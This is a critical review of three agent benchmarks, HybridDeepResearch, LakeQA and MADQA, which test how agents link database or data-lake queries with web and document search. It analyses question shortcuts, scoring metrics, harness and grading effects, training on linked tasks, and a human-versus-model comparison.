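HybridDeepResearch, a test from the data company Snowflake and several universities, suits agents that can query a whole database, which neither system that Park and colleagues ran on SPARTA could do. The agent gets a question, a database and a web search tool, and chooses the order in which to use the two tools. *Benchmarking Hybrid Deep Research Across Database Querying and Web Search* describes the 380 questions, all written to need both tools. The agent doesn't see a list of tables at the start, so it has to find out what the database contains.

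The questions follow three patterns. Snowflake's announcement of the test, *HybridDeepResearch* (2026), illustrates them with a company that buys batteries.

| Pattern | Questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Database first | 203 | Find our main battery supplier, then check the news for a port strike at its manufacturing hub. |
| Search first | 58 | Find out which battery maker is on strike in Rotterdam, then total our spending with it. |
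| Parallel | 119 | Which of our top-tier suppliers does the Rotterdam strike affect? |

The first two patterns each go in one direction, and the supplier's name connects the database and the web. In a typical failure on the first pattern, the agent finds the right supplier in the database but then searches the web for battery strikes in general, and reports on another company with heavy news coverage.

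A hard set of 120 questions, 40 of each pattern, allows cheaper testing. The questions were chosen partly based on where agents failed in pilot runs. The set includes 40 of the 58 search-first questions but only 40 of the 203 database-first ones. Selection could therefore be much stricter for database-first questions, so the hard set is a poor guide to which direction is harder.

### From a news database to the Lhop people

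In one database-first question, the agent must search a database of news-site sessions for countries with exactly four sessions, all in the "average performance" group, and a mean engagement score between 0.4 and 0.5. From these, it must pick the country with the longest average session. It must then name an ethnic group that lives there near a border city and whose dress resembles that of a community spanning "that country, Nepal, and India".

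1. The agent finds the table of sessions and works out which ones count as average. The reference query does this by ranking every session on two measures and setting aside those at the extremes of both.
2. It groups the sessions by country, applies the conditions and sorts by length. The query returns Bhutan, which is the bridge.
3. It searches the web for an ethnic group in Bhutan that fits the clues, and finds the Lhop people.

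To ensure that a question like this needs both tools, the makers started from a name in a database cell and wrote the database half and the search half separately around it. They also blurred the search clues, for example by changing "2012" to "the 2010s", and dropped search questions that a model could answer from memory or by pasting the whole question into a search engine. After joining the halves, they ran the single-tool filter. Four doctoral researchers, all authors of the paper, checked the remaining questions.

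These steps leave some gaps. For example, the question doesn't mention Bhutan, but only a few countries could share a community with Nepal and India, so an agent without a database could reasonably try Bhutan first.

Parallel questions are even easier to guess. In one, the web clues fit Finland and Estonia, the database query returns ten countries, and only Finland is on both lists. An agent that used only the web and then guessed would be right half the time. With eight independent guesses, it would have a 99.6% chance of being right at least once (1 − 0.5⁸). Even if it guessed at random from the database's ten countries, it would have a 57% chance of being right at least once in eight tries.

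### Scores in September and October

Both papers on this test run each agent eight times on every question. *Pass@8* is the share of questions the agent answers correctly at least once, and *avg@8* is the share of all tries that succeed. The October results come from *HybridResearcher* (Yoon, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which shares eight authors with the first paper. Each entry in the table gives pass@8, then avg@8, on the hard set.

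| Model | Month | Search first | Database first | Parallel | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Sept. | 45.0 / 19.1 | 40.0 / 19.7 | 77.5 / 43.4 | 54.2 / 27.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Sept. | 32.5 / 12.8 | 47.5 / 27.5 | 77.5 / 44.1 | 52.5 / 28.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Oct. | 57.5 / 30.3 | 52.5 / 36.3 | 87.5 / 45.3 | 65.8 / 37.3 |
| GLM-5.2 | Sept. | 30.0 / 6.9 | 45.0 / 21.6 | 77.5 / 46.6 | 50.8 / 25.0 |
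| GLM-5.2 | Oct. | 65.0 / 32.2 | 47.5 / 27.5 | 77.5 / 55.9 | 63.3 / 38.5 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Sept. | 30.0 / 9.7 | 15.0 / 2.8 | 57.5 / 32.2 | 34.2 / 14.9 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Oct. | 52.5 / 32.5 | 32.5 / 13.8 | 72.5 / 34.1 | 52.5 / 26.8 |

The models hardly changed between the two months, but their scores rose by 12 to 18 points. Only part of the rise came from the *harness*, the software that passes a model's tool calls to the database and the search engine. Yoon and colleagues used their own harness, while all the September figures here come from smolagents. They also ran GLM-5.2 in smolagents, where it scored 62.5, so about 12 of its 12.5 extra points came from something other than the harness. For Qwen3.5-397B, the new harness accounts for 6.7 of the 18.3 extra points.

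A change in marking is a likely cause. In September, an agent's table for a search-first question had to match the reference table after a program lined up the columns. In October, a language model judged whether the two tables gave the same answer, ignoring differences of presentation. GLM-5.2's search-first score in smolagents rose from 30 to 55, by far its largest change. The search tool also changed, and the September version showed the agent only the first 100 characters of each extract.

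In October, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-397B did better on search-first questions than on database-first ones, although Snowflake's announcement calls search-first questions the hardest "by a wide margin". The finding that parallel questions are the easiest is more secure, because it holds for every model in both months. With 40 questions per pattern, though, the margin of error on a pass@8 score near 50 is about 15 points either way. The hard set also contains 12 pairs of exact duplicates.

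At least one reference answer is doubtful. Five clues lead to Monaco, and the agent must list the five most reliable data flows involving Monaco. For each, it must give the average score "across all flows in that same channel protocol", but the reference query averages only the flows that involve Monaco. For the Blockchain flow, the reference average is 0.7845, the same as the flow's own score, presumably because only one Blockchain flow involves Monaco. An agent that took "all flows" literally would get a different average. Both harnesses in the September paper found Monaco but failed on this question, which the paper attributes to a wrong aggregation or formula, though the reference may be partly at fault.

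In October, Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed 41 of the 120 questions on all eight tries. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* warns that when a frontier model scores zero over many tries, the task is usually broken. Eight tries is not many, but someone should check those 41 questions. Neither paper gives a human score, which would also help show how many of the 41 are sound.

### At least once in eight

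Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 79 questions at least once in eight tries (65.8%) and succeeded on 358 of its 960 tries (37.3%). On those 79 questions, it succeeded on an average of about 4.5 of the eight tries.

If every question had been equally hard for Claude, with a 37.3% chance of success on each try, it would have solved nearly 98% of them at least once in eight tries (1 − 0.627⁸). It solved 66%, so the questions vary a lot in difficulty. The average doesn't show this, as Milletarì and Kundu (2026) explain in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*. Even on the questions it solved, Claude often failed on other tries.

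For a person who asks once, 37.3 is the relevant number. Pass@8 would be the better guide if the person could easily recognise the right answer among eight, as a programmer can by running tests on eight versions of a program, but someone asking for the name of an ethnic group has no such check. Taking the most common of the eight answers isn't safe either. With the smaller models that Yoon and colleagues trained, the same wrong answer came up at least four times in eight on as many as 18 of the 40 database-first questions.

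A stricter measure, *pass^k*, is the share of questions that an agent answers correctly on all k tries. Neither paper reports it, but the other two scores give an upper bound. Claude solved 79 questions at least once, with 358 successes in total, so it can have solved at most 39 questions, or about a third of the hard set, on all eight tries.

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) finds similar gaps in newer models. It ran models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks. Kimi-K3 solved 93.9% of the tasks at least once but only 17.6% every time. The ranking of models also depends on the measure, as GPT-6 Astra came fifth by average score but second by the share of tasks it solved on all 20 tries.

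In October, Claude scored 35 points higher on parallel questions than on database-first ones by pass@8, but only 9 points higher by avg@8. It solved 35 of the 40 parallel questions at least once, and got those right in only about four of eight attempts on average. It solved fewer database-first questions, 21, but got those right more often, in about 5.5 of eight attempts. We would expect this if short lists of candidates let an agent get some parallel questions right by luck.

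More varied attempts can also raise pass@8 without making an agent more reliable. On all 380 questions, the makers compared smolagents, where one agent does everything, with MiroFlow, where a main agent delegates parts of the job to others. With Qwen3.5-397B and live web search, MiroFlow had a higher pass@8 than smolagents (66.3 vs. 59.0) but a similar avg@8 (32.4 vs. 32.8).

### Training on one source at a time

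Companies have plenty of training data for database queries and for web search, but very little that links the two. Yoon and colleagues therefore first tested whether a model that learns each skill separately can combine them. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a small model with 4 billion parameters, on successful runs from database tasks, search tasks, or both. They then did the same with a mixture that included linked tasks, where the output of one tool is the input to the other.

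| Training | Pass@8 | Questions solved, of 120 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.8 | 37 |
| Database tasks only | 31.7 | 38 |
| Search tasks only | 15.8 | 19 |
| Both, as separate tasks | 29.2 | 35 |
| Mixture with linked tasks | 59.2 | 71 |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 60.8 | 73 |

Database training raised the model's score by one question. Search training halved the score, perhaps because the model learned to search when it should have queried the database. Training on both skills left the score about the same as before training.

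Yoon and colleagues report that the model with both skills nearly "recovered" on parallel questions but did poorly on directional ones. They don't give separate scores for the two types. If "recovered" means returning to the 20 parallel questions the untrained model solved, the model solved about 15 of the 80 directional ones, against 17 before training. If it means reaching the 31 solved by the model with linked training, it solved only about 4 directional ones. Either way, training the skills separately did not teach the model to use a result from one source in searching the other. Talmor and colleagues' routing system had a similar weakness on MultiModalQA.

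### Teachers that skipped the database

One remedy is to write linked questions, have a much larger "teacher" model solve them, and train the small model on the runs that reach the right answer. Yoon and colleagues found that in 79.5% of the runs accepted this way, the teacher never made a substantive database query and answered from memory instead.

This happens easily because names in real databases are often famous. If a question requires finding Google Photos in the database and then its owner on the web, a teacher that guesses the app can answer without using either source. Because the final answer is right, a filter that checks only answers keeps the run, and the small model trains on an example that skips a step. Yoon and colleagues warn that a model trained on such runs learns to guess the linking entity instead of looking it up. That is plausible, but they give no score for a model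 trained this way, so the size of the harm is unknown. They also don't report how often the teacher skipped the database in the final training data.

### Building a task around a hidden bridge

Their solution starts with an existing question of known difficulty and adds the missing half. One seed question is which technology has the highest average operating capacity among a company's larger energy assets. The query returns "Gas Supply", which can serve as the bridge because it doesn't appear in the question.

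Yoon and colleagues then invent facts about it and write a web page for each one. The gas supply system received the Kavedi Initiative Award, someone called Kesebu Cone led the development of a gas supply unit for the Arctic, and a company called Koneri Dynamics bought a gas supply network in Europe. The question leaves out these names and asks which one organization funds the award, employs the developer as an adviser and invests alongside the company. The answer is Vasewihu Industries.

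No model can have memorized Vasewihu Industries, because it is invented. Guessing from the web pages is also hard. Three other invented organizations each meet two of the three conditions, and for each fact there are eight to ten pages with one wrong detail, such as the date or the place. The agent can search all of these pages as part of a collection of 21 million documents, most of them real.

For search-first tasks, Yoon and colleagues hide a value that the query filters on. One seed question is about voting precincts in Wilson county. The finished question replaces "Wilson" with clues about three invented organizations that serve the county, so the agent must identify the county before it can write the query. They keep such a task only if deleting the filter changes the query's result. The SPARTA paper describes no such check.

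Questions about famous bridge entities are designed to catch models that answer from memory. For Google Photos, an invented page cites a 2025 industry report that names Jivoka Networks as the app's parent company. The question asks for the parent according to that report, so "Alphabet" is wrong.

Tasks that start from web-search questions are less protected against solutions that skip the database. In one example, the database returns the title of a sitcom episode, "Bust!", which is one of a long series of clues. But the question ends by asking who played a former naval commando in a film about enhanced sharks, and an earlier clue describes a sci-fi horror sequel. Those details are enough to identify *Deep Blue Sea 2* and its star, Rob Mayes, the reference answer, without querying the database. Yoon and colleagues check that the hidden title doesn't appear in the question, but this check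 doesn't ensure that the answer depends on the title.

### Where the gain came from

The mixture behind the score of 59.2 also contains plain database questions and simpler linked questions from an earlier project, HyDRA. Each linked question pairs a query with a single Wikipedia passage. Yoon and colleagues added the data in stages. The scores are pass@8.

| Training data | Search first | Database first | Parallel | All |
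|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 20.0 | 50.0 | 30.8 |
| Simple linked questions and database questions | 45.0 | 22.5 | 75.0 | 47.5 |
| Plus tasks built from search questions | 52.5 | 30.0 | 80.0 | 54.2 |
| Plus tasks built from database questions | 65.0 | 35.0 | 77.5 | 59.2 |

The first stage added nearly 17 of the 28 points. Database questions alone had produced almost no improvement, so the simple linked questions probably account for most of that gain. The elaborate tasks with invented companies and hidden counties added the other 12 points, mostly on directional questions.

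Some of the improvement came from finishing more runs, not from linking sources better. The untrained model gave no answer in 50.8% of its runs, usually because it repeated itself until it reached its output limit. After the mixed training, it answered in 96.8% of runs, and its avg@8 rose from 7.7 to 23.8. If its unfinished runs would have been right as often as its finished ones, finishing every run would have raised the score to about 15.7, which is half the gain. The true share is probably smaller, since the model may have got stuck on the harder questions. The models trained on separate skills had also learned from runs that ended in an answer, but they hardly improved.

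Database-first questions remained the hardest for the small model, but the database step was rarely the problem. The trained model's queries failed to return the bridge in only 2.5% of runs, while in 59.4% of runs the right answer never appeared in any search result or page it opened. The model could be failing to link the two steps, or the search could be hard even when it knows where to start. Giving it "Bhutan" and asking only the search half would separate these explanations. Neither paper reports such a test, although both halves of each question are available from the dataset's construction.

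The final stage, reinforcement learning, rewards the model for runs that reach the right answer. It added only two questions to pass@8 but raised avg@8 from 23.8 to 27.2, so the model became somewhat more consistent. Yoon and colleagues trained on about 700 tasks, chosen from 21,000 because they were neither too easy nor impossible. Training on all 21,000 instead lowered avg@8 to 21.0.

During training, the model also learned to search less and read more, going from 38.6 searches and 7 opened pages per run to 18.7 searches and 14.3 pages. It still gives up too soon. In 82.0% of its wrong answers, it mentioned a lack of time, the effort already spent or a guess, although the median run used only 41 of the 300 available turns.

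The finished model, HybridResearcher-4B, beats Qwen3.5-397B by 8.3 points on pass@8 but is about level with it on avg@8 (27.2 versus 26.8). It trails Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 5 points on pass@8 and by 10 on avg@8.

The model also improved on tests of each skill alone. Its pass@8 rose from 54.0 to 62.2 on BrowseComp, which requires difficult web searches, and from 59.3 to 63.0 on a set of database questions. But the only test of linking the two skills is HybridDeepResearch, whose questions resemble the training tasks in form because some of the same people built both by joining a database half to a search half. A linked test built by other people would show how far the skill carries over.

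### Larger models without linked training

In the experiment, separate skills did not combine by themselves in one 4-billion-parameter model. Yoon and colleagues did not repeat the single-source training on a larger model, and larger models' scores suggest that the result might differ.

HybridDeepResearch tested several sizes of Qwen3.5, without this linked training, in smolagents on the full set of 380 questions. From the 4-billion to the 397-billion-parameter version, pass@8 rose from 12.1 to 51.7 on search-first questions, from 21.7 to 41.9 on database-first questions, and from 72.3 to 84.0 on parallel questions, which had less room for improvement. Scores did not always rise with size, as the 27-billion version beat the 122-billion one, but the gains from larger models were greatest on questions that require passing a result from one tool to the other.

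Size may not be the only reason. Larger models may have seen linked tasks in ordinary training, and they may be better at each half of the task. The strongest evidence would come from training the 27-billion or 397-billion-parameter version on separate skills and testing it on each pattern. Neither paper tests newer models such as Claude Opus 5 or GPT-6 Astra, both of which appear in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, so the two papers' scores don't show how well the best current models link a database to the web.

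## LakeQA: chains through forty million files

HybridDeepResearch gives an agent one database and a web search tool. LakeQA, published in June 2026 by researchers at Columbia University, New York University and Barnard College, gives the agent a *data lake*, a large store of files in many formats with no common structure. The lake holds about 40 million files, totaling 9.5 terabytes. They come from the English Wikipedia and from an archive of Data.gov, the US government's open-data site, which includes reports, web pages and tables with up to millions of rows. An agent can search the lake, download files and run Python code on them.

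The test has 1,007 questions, including a subset of 135 for cheaper runs. For each question, an annotator picked a document and wrote a small question that it answers. The annotator then looked for another document that was useful only to someone who had the first answer, and repeated this to build a chain. Finally, the annotator turned the chain into one question and removed words that would give the files away. For example, "vadir", which appears in a file's name, became "violent incidents". At least four people, including a doctoral student in computer science, checked every question.

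*LakeQA* gives an average of 13.1 documents per question, 2.1 from Wikipedia and 11.1 from Data.gov. The project's website gives only 7.67. *SANA* (Wijaya, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a later study by some of the same researchers, counts 6.9 for the subset, where the original figures add up to 14.7. The higher figures may include the description files that accompany many tables. LakeQA's chains are much longer by any of these counts than those in HybridQA and OTT-QA, whose questions need fewer than two documents on average.

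### From Clinton Hill to one school

One question asks for the elementary school in or next to Clinton Hill, a Brooklyn neighbourhood, that had an average class size of at most 10 in each year from 2008 to 2011 and the fewest violent incidents.

| Hop | Source | What the agent learns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | **Text**: Wikipedia article on Clinton Hill | The adjacent neighbourhoods, such as Fort Greene and Bedford-Stuyvesant |
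| 2 | **Table**: school locations, 2013–14 | The elementary schools there, such as PS 003 and PS 009 |
| 3–5 | **Tables**: class sizes for three school years | Which of these schools stayed at 10 or below every year |
| 6–8 | **Tables**: violent incidents for the same years | Which of the remaining schools had the fewest |

The answer is PS 056 Lewis H. Latimer. An agent that checked only the first two years of class sizes would have kept PS 009, whose averages were 10, 9 and then 13.

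Only the first hop requires reading prose. It gives the agent a list of neighbourhoods to use with the tables, so if the agent misses one, it may miss the right school. LakeQA counts one hop per document, but the agent can look up the three years in any order, so the longest chain of dependent steps is about four.

Joining the tables can be harder than finding them. Koutras, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Data Agents Need a Map*, point out that New York's datasets store each school's six-character code under many different column names. The location table is also from 2013–14, so it presumably leaves out any school that had closed since 2011.

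### Ways round the chain

Another question requires tables first and then text. The first part is to find which Missouri state agency stayed in the top five for spending on professional services from 2021 to 2023 and had the most employees on average. The second is to find who founded the historically Black university in the city where that agency has its headquarters. The answer to the first part, found using six tables of spending and pay, is the Department of Corrections. Its headquarters are in Jefferson City, where James Milton Turner founded Lincoln University.

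But Jefferson City is Missouri's capital, where state agencies usually have their headquarters. An agent could guess the city and get the right answer without reading any of the six tables.

A question about Washington State has a similar shortcut. It describes a county by its population, its border with Idaho and four years of school test results, then asks how many students are enrolled in the school district of the city in that county that has a land-grant university. The state's best-known land-grant university is Washington State University, in Pullman, so the test results aren't needed to identify the district. The reworded question also leaves out the school year, so it has no single answer.

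Under the annotation guidelines, reviewers should avoid chains with steps that can be skipped, but two examples are too few to show how many such chains remain. Every question must use Data.gov but can omit Wikipedia, so some questions may need only tables.

### Documents returned and documents opened

LakeQA lists the documents that each question needs and measures recall, the share of them that an agent found. It measures recall separately for *returned* documents, which appeared in the agent's search results, and *opened* documents, which the agent went on to read or query. If a question needs eight documents, and the agent sees four in its search results and opens one, its recall is 50% for returned documents and 12.5% for opened ones.

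| Model | EM | Recall, returned | Recall, opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32.9 | 42.4 | 13.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.4 | 38.9 | 6.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 16.0 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.4 | 26.6 | 5.9 |
| GPT-5-mini | 5.2 | 8.6 | 2.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5.1 | 5.0 | 0.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (subset only) | 45.9 | 54.1 | 20.0 |

On the subset, Claude Opus 4.5 was well ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored 33.3, and GPT-5.2, which scored 17.0, with a margin of error of about eight points. The models' release dates range from December 2024 for Llama-3.3-70B to late 2025 for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. An earlier abstract of *LakeQA* reported 14.7 for GPT-5.2, so scores from different versions of the paper are not interchangeable.

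Exact match rarely rejects a correct answer over its wording, because about 70% of the subset's answers are numbers or dates. A model judge accepted only one more answer from GPT-5.2 than exact match did, "Pittsburgh, PA" for "Pittsburgh, Pennsylvania". The "Human" column in the table reporting this comparison shows how many of the models' answers people accepted as correct. Nobody measured how well people answer LakeQA's questions themselves.

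Searches by GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had similar recall, but Claude opened about twice as many of the returned documents and scored nearly twice as high. The difference in their scores therefore arose mostly after the search.

Models often answered correctly without opening all the listed documents. Claude Opus 4.5 got 45.9% of questions right. If it had opened every listed document for those questions, its recall for opened documents would be at least 45.9%, assuming that recall is averaged over questions. Its recall was 20.0%, so it got more than half of its correct answers without opening the full set. DeepSeek-R1 got about 160 questions right while opening less than 1% of the listed documents.

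Some of those answers probably came from memory or from shortcuts like the one in the Missouri question. Others may have come from different files that hold the same facts, since the list gives only one set of documents per question. Running the models without tools would show how much they already knew. Without that run, low recall is weak evidence that missing documents caused the wrong answers.

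### Longer chains

*LakeQA* groups its questions by number of documents: up to 8, 9 to 13, 14 to 18, and more than 18. Average scores fall substantially as the number rises. *LakeQA* attributes this to errors that build up along the chain, as would be expected if step errors multiply.

The limit on tool calls may also contribute. According to Wijaya and colleagues, LakeQA allows 30 calls and ten minutes per question. If a question involves more than 18 documents, the agent has fewer than two calls per document for searching, listing files, downloading and calculating. It can download up to five files in one call, but it still has little room for mistakes.

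### Search failures and reasoning failures

LakeQA concludes that search is the main bottleneck and reasoning over the evidence is secondary. Part of its evidence is a breakdown of three models' runs on the 135-question subset by how far each run got.

| Furthest point reached | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No required dataset in the search results | 31 | 112 | 20 |
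| Required dataset returned, but no required file opened | 56 | 10 | 19 |
| Required file downloaded, but not inspected or used | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Required file inspected or used, but answer wrong | 20 | 10 | 49 |
| Correct answer | 24 | 3 | 45 |

The conclusion fits GPT-5.2, because 91 of its 111 failures came before it had inspected or used any required file. It fits Claude Sonnet 4.5 less well, because 49 of its 90 failures came after it had done so.

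Even for GPT-5.2, the conclusion depends on how one classifies the 56 runs in which the agent had a required dataset in its search results and opened none of its files. The makers count these as failures of "search and exploration". But their website describes the gap between returned and opened documents as a reasoning failure. The choice changes the result a great deal:

| Share of failures due to search | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
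|---|---|---|---|
| If search ends when a required dataset is returned | 28% | 85% | 22% |
| If search ends when a required file is inspected or used | 82% | 92% | 46% |

Neither line is clearly the right one. On the subset, only about one in fifty of the datasets returned to GPT-5.2 was on the list for its question, and the search tool returned identifiers without descriptions. The agent's instructions include a warning that a dataset called "traffic-incidents-2020" could come from any city. Choosing from such results takes judgement, but a better search tool would make the choice much easier.

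The counts can also understate search failures. A run reaches the fourth row of the first table as soon as the agent inspects or uses one required file. If an agent read the Clinton Hill article but never found the incident tables, its wrong answer would be counted in that row. Claude Sonnet 4.5 opened only 12.7% of the listed documents on the subset, so many of its 49 late failures may have involved missing evidence.

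In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a full-text search tool over samples of 10,000 to 50,000 documents. It scored between 31.1 and 37.0, compared with 33.3 without the tool. If the samples contained the documents it needed, this suggests that search was not its main limitation.

### The same questions with better tools

Wijaya and colleagues test the conclusion more directly by replacing parts of the system with near-perfect versions. The ideal search returns only documents from the list for the question. The ideal plan gives the agent the right sequence of smaller questions. The ideal data analysis tool corrects the agent's code and returns the known intermediate answer when the agent asks for the right calculation on the right file. For example, an agent that filters a crime table for "Bronx" when the file has "BRONX" would normally count 0 complaints, but with the ideal tool it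 gets 18,613.

LakeQA tests two small models, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.4-nano, on the 135 questions. A model graded the answers. These are the numbers of correct answers, converted from the reported percentages.

| Parts made ideal | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5.4-nano |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76 | 28 |
| Plan and search | 78 | 39 |
| Plan and data analysis | 85 | 31 |
| Search and data analysis | 90 | 46 |
| All three | 103 | 50 |

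GPT-5-mini answered only 3 questions correctly in the original test, but 76 with no ideal parts when Wijaya and colleagues gave it a keyword search over the files' contents, descriptions of the results, summaries of long conversations and a prompt to change course when it repeated itself. They caution that this isn't a direct reproduction, but the original score of 2.2% evidently reflected the tools much more than the model's limits. The improvement also supports the original conclusion for GPT-5-mini, which had found no required dataset in 112 runs, although the experiment doesn't separate the effect of better search from that of the other changes.

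With reasonable tools in place, search mattered less. When GPT-5-mini had an ideal plan and ideal search but still had to analyse the data itself, it gave only two more correct answers. When the plan, search and data analysis were all ideal, going back to keyword search led to 18 fewer correct answers, and going back to ordinary data analysis led to 25 fewer. The weaker GPT-5.4-nano lost more from the change in search (19) than from the change in analysis (11). The difference between the two models may be partly chance, but neither result shows that reasoning is secondary for every agent.

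The comparison somewhat favours data analysis, because the ideal analysis tool sometimes returns an answer, while ideal search returns only documents. Even with all three parts ideal, GPT-5-mini got 32 questions wrong. In some of its errors across the experiments, the correct value or evidence had appeared in the run, but the agent submitted something else.

Results on KramaBench, a test of data-science tasks on fewer than 1,800 files, support the same conclusion. Koutras and colleagues report that the best system scored 55% when it had to search the whole collection and 62% when given the right files, so finding files explained only a small part of its errors. They also cite evidence that over 60% of a strong coding agent's failures came from misreading what the data meant, for example by joining tables whose identifiers didn't match. Search should matter more in LakeQA, whose collection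 is more than 20,000 times larger.

### Newer models on a smaller lake

There seem to be no published scores for newer models on the full test. The closest results come from *Unsupervised Tool Evolution for Coding Agents in Data-Lake Analytics* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which tested Claude Sonnet 5 and three other models in October on a tables-only version of the test. This version keeps 130 questions whose last step uses a table and adds any fact from a removed text source to the question. The Brooklyn question would therefore have to name the neighbourhoods around Clinton Hill, so an agent would no longer need to get from text to tables.

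Yang and colleagues used 80 of the questions for testing. They also had language models build reusable tools for the lake in advance, such as a searchable catalogue of its files.

| Claude Sonnet 5, accuracy on 80 questions | 15 steps allowed | 30 steps allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tools | 35.8 | 59.6 |
| Tools built in advance | 57.5 | 68.3 |

Doubling the step limit raised the score with ordinary tools by 24 points. The prepared tools added 22 points under the lower limit but only 9 under the higher one, probably because they save steps agents would otherwise spend opening and cleaning files. Much of Claude Sonnet 5's difficulty thus came from the step limit.

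Its 59.6 can't be compared with Claude Sonnet 4.5's 32.9 on the full test, because the tables-only lake has 4,180 tables, roughly one ten-thousandth of the number of files in the original, and the questions take at most five hops.

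## People and agents compared on the same documents: MADQA

MADQA (Multimodal Agentic Document Question Answering) has a human score, unlike HybridDeepResearch and LakeQA, where nobody knows how agents compare with a careful person. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) introduced MADQA in March, and Borchmann, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2026) presented the results at the ICML conference in *How Agents and Humans Reason Over Document Collections*. They gave people and language models the same 500 questions and search engine, and logged every search. Only 17.3% of the questions need evidence from more than one page, so the test is more informative about mixed evidence than about long chains of reasoning.

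### Eight hundred PDFs

The evidence is 800 PDF files, totalling 18,619 pages, from DocumentCloud, where news outlets, government agencies and other organisations publish documents. The files range from tax filings and toxicology reports to restaurant menus. Half have five pages or fewer, and the longest has 859. The team looked for clusters of related documents, such as successive annual reports, so that a question could compare them.

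Professional annotators wrote all 2,250 questions. The team then had a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, classify each question by the kind of evidence it called for, given the correct pages. Running text was enough for only 42%. About 33% benefit from the layout of a form, 22% from the rows and columns of a table, and 15% from visual marks such as ticked boxes, stamps, handwriting or charts. Some questions fall into two of these groups. One question asks which state had the highest score for policies and programs in a 2015 ranking of bicycle-friendly states. The page shows the scores only as shades of blue, so searching the text cannot find the answer, Minnesota.

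A question that benefits from a table may not need a passage as well. Most MADQA questions have their evidence on a single page, and the system has to handle that evidence in whatever form it takes. In this respect, MADQA is closer to ManyModalQA than to HybridQA.

MADQA calls a question multi-hop if its evidence is on more than one page. One such question asks for Minnesota's total excess revenue from building permits for 2014 through 2019. One report covers the years through 2018 and another adds 2019, so a reader can look up the two parts in either order. For another question, the sodium level in a test result is on one page and the normal range is on a different page.

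### The test for people

Human annotators received the 500 test questions in 20 batches of 25. Borchmann and colleagues don't report how many people took part or their backgrounds, so we can't tell from the human score whether specialists would do better, though expertise mattered a great deal on FinQA.

The annotators used BM25 keyword search, which ranks pages by the words they share with the query, much as TF-IDF does. The search also accepted exact phrases, wildcards and operators such as AND and NOT. The models used the same kind of search, and each search returned images of the five top-ranked pages. A model had ten steps and had to answer on the last, so it could search at most nine times.

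The two set-ups differed in an important way because people could use a PDF viewer to turn from a page in the search results to any other page of the same document, while the models saw only the pages that the search returned.

The choice of test questions, on the other hand, probably favoured people. The team ran 16 models on all 2,250 questions and reserved 100 of the 500 places in the test set for questions that at most one model had solved. As with the filtering of HybridQA, this probably lowers the models' scores, so a tie on the test set could mean that the best model would be slightly ahead on the full set.

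A language model judged the answers by meaning, not exact wording. These are the percentages correct.

| | All questions | Several pages of one document | Several documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, with search | 82.2 | 79.6 | 72.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 82.2 | 66.8 | 73.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.6 | 66.8 | 82.0 |
| GPT-5 | 77.7 | 60.1 | 74.0 |
| People, right pages supplied | 99.4 | 100.0 | 98.0 |

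People and Gemini 3 Pro tied overall, with a margin of error of about three points. People led by 13 points when the evidence was spread over several pages of one document, where being able to turn the pages helps most. When the evidence was in several documents, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored ten points higher than people. All three models date from 2025, so newer ones may well have passed the human score.

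### Equal scores on different questions

On 107 of the 500 questions, either people or Gemini 3 Pro answered correctly, but not both. People alone were right on 54 and the model alone on 53. People got 86 questions wrong, so both were wrong on 33 (86 − 53) and both were right on the remaining 360. Choosing the correct answer whenever either had it would have scored 93.4%, about eleven points more than either scored alone.

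The team measures agreement with Cohen's kappa, which compares the observed agreement with what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

People and Gemini 3 Pro were both right or both wrong on 78.6% of the questions. Two solvers who are each right about 83% of the time would agree on about 71% even if their mistakes were unrelated. The reported kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is 0.24, compared with about 0.43 for pairs of models with similar accuracy.

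Borchmann and colleagues conclude that people and models have different competencies, but human slips could also explain why their errors differ. Many of the human errors were slips. Asked which trousers a workplace did *not* allow, one person listed the permitted ones. Another gave the second-largest penalty in a legal case instead of the largest. Asked what water-related act Pennsylvania had introduced, someone took "act" to mean a deed and answered that the state had opened a bridge. Slips like these are more or less random, so they rarely match anyone else's errors. Two people might also disagree with each other on a hundred questions, but the team didn't compare one person's answers with another's.

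People and the model made different kinds of errors. In 64% of the cases where only the person failed, the person had found a correct page but misread it. Where only the model failed, it had missed the document in 43% of cases and misread the page in another 43%. A second reader would catch many of the human errors, but the model also needs better searches.

### After one search

After a single search, people had answered about 50% of all the questions correctly, while Gemini 3 Pro had answered about 12%. The model matched their accuracy only when it could search up to nine times.

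Gemini 3 Pro's first searches weren't much worse than people's. They found the right document about 70% of the time, compared with about 80% for people. That ten-point difference can't account for a 38-point gap in answers.

The rest probably has two causes. The model may have been slow to stop searching, and a question counts here only if the solver has answered it by that point. People were right on 86.4% of the questions for which they searched once, so to reach 50% they must have stopped after one search on nearly 60% of the questions. The other likely cause is the viewer, which let a person who had found the right report leaf through it to the right table, while the model needed another search. A fairer test would force the model to answer after one search or give it a tool for turning pages.

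The number of searches allowed also changes the ranking. With three or fewer searches, Gemini 3 Pro did worse than both people and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### Does extra searching pay off?

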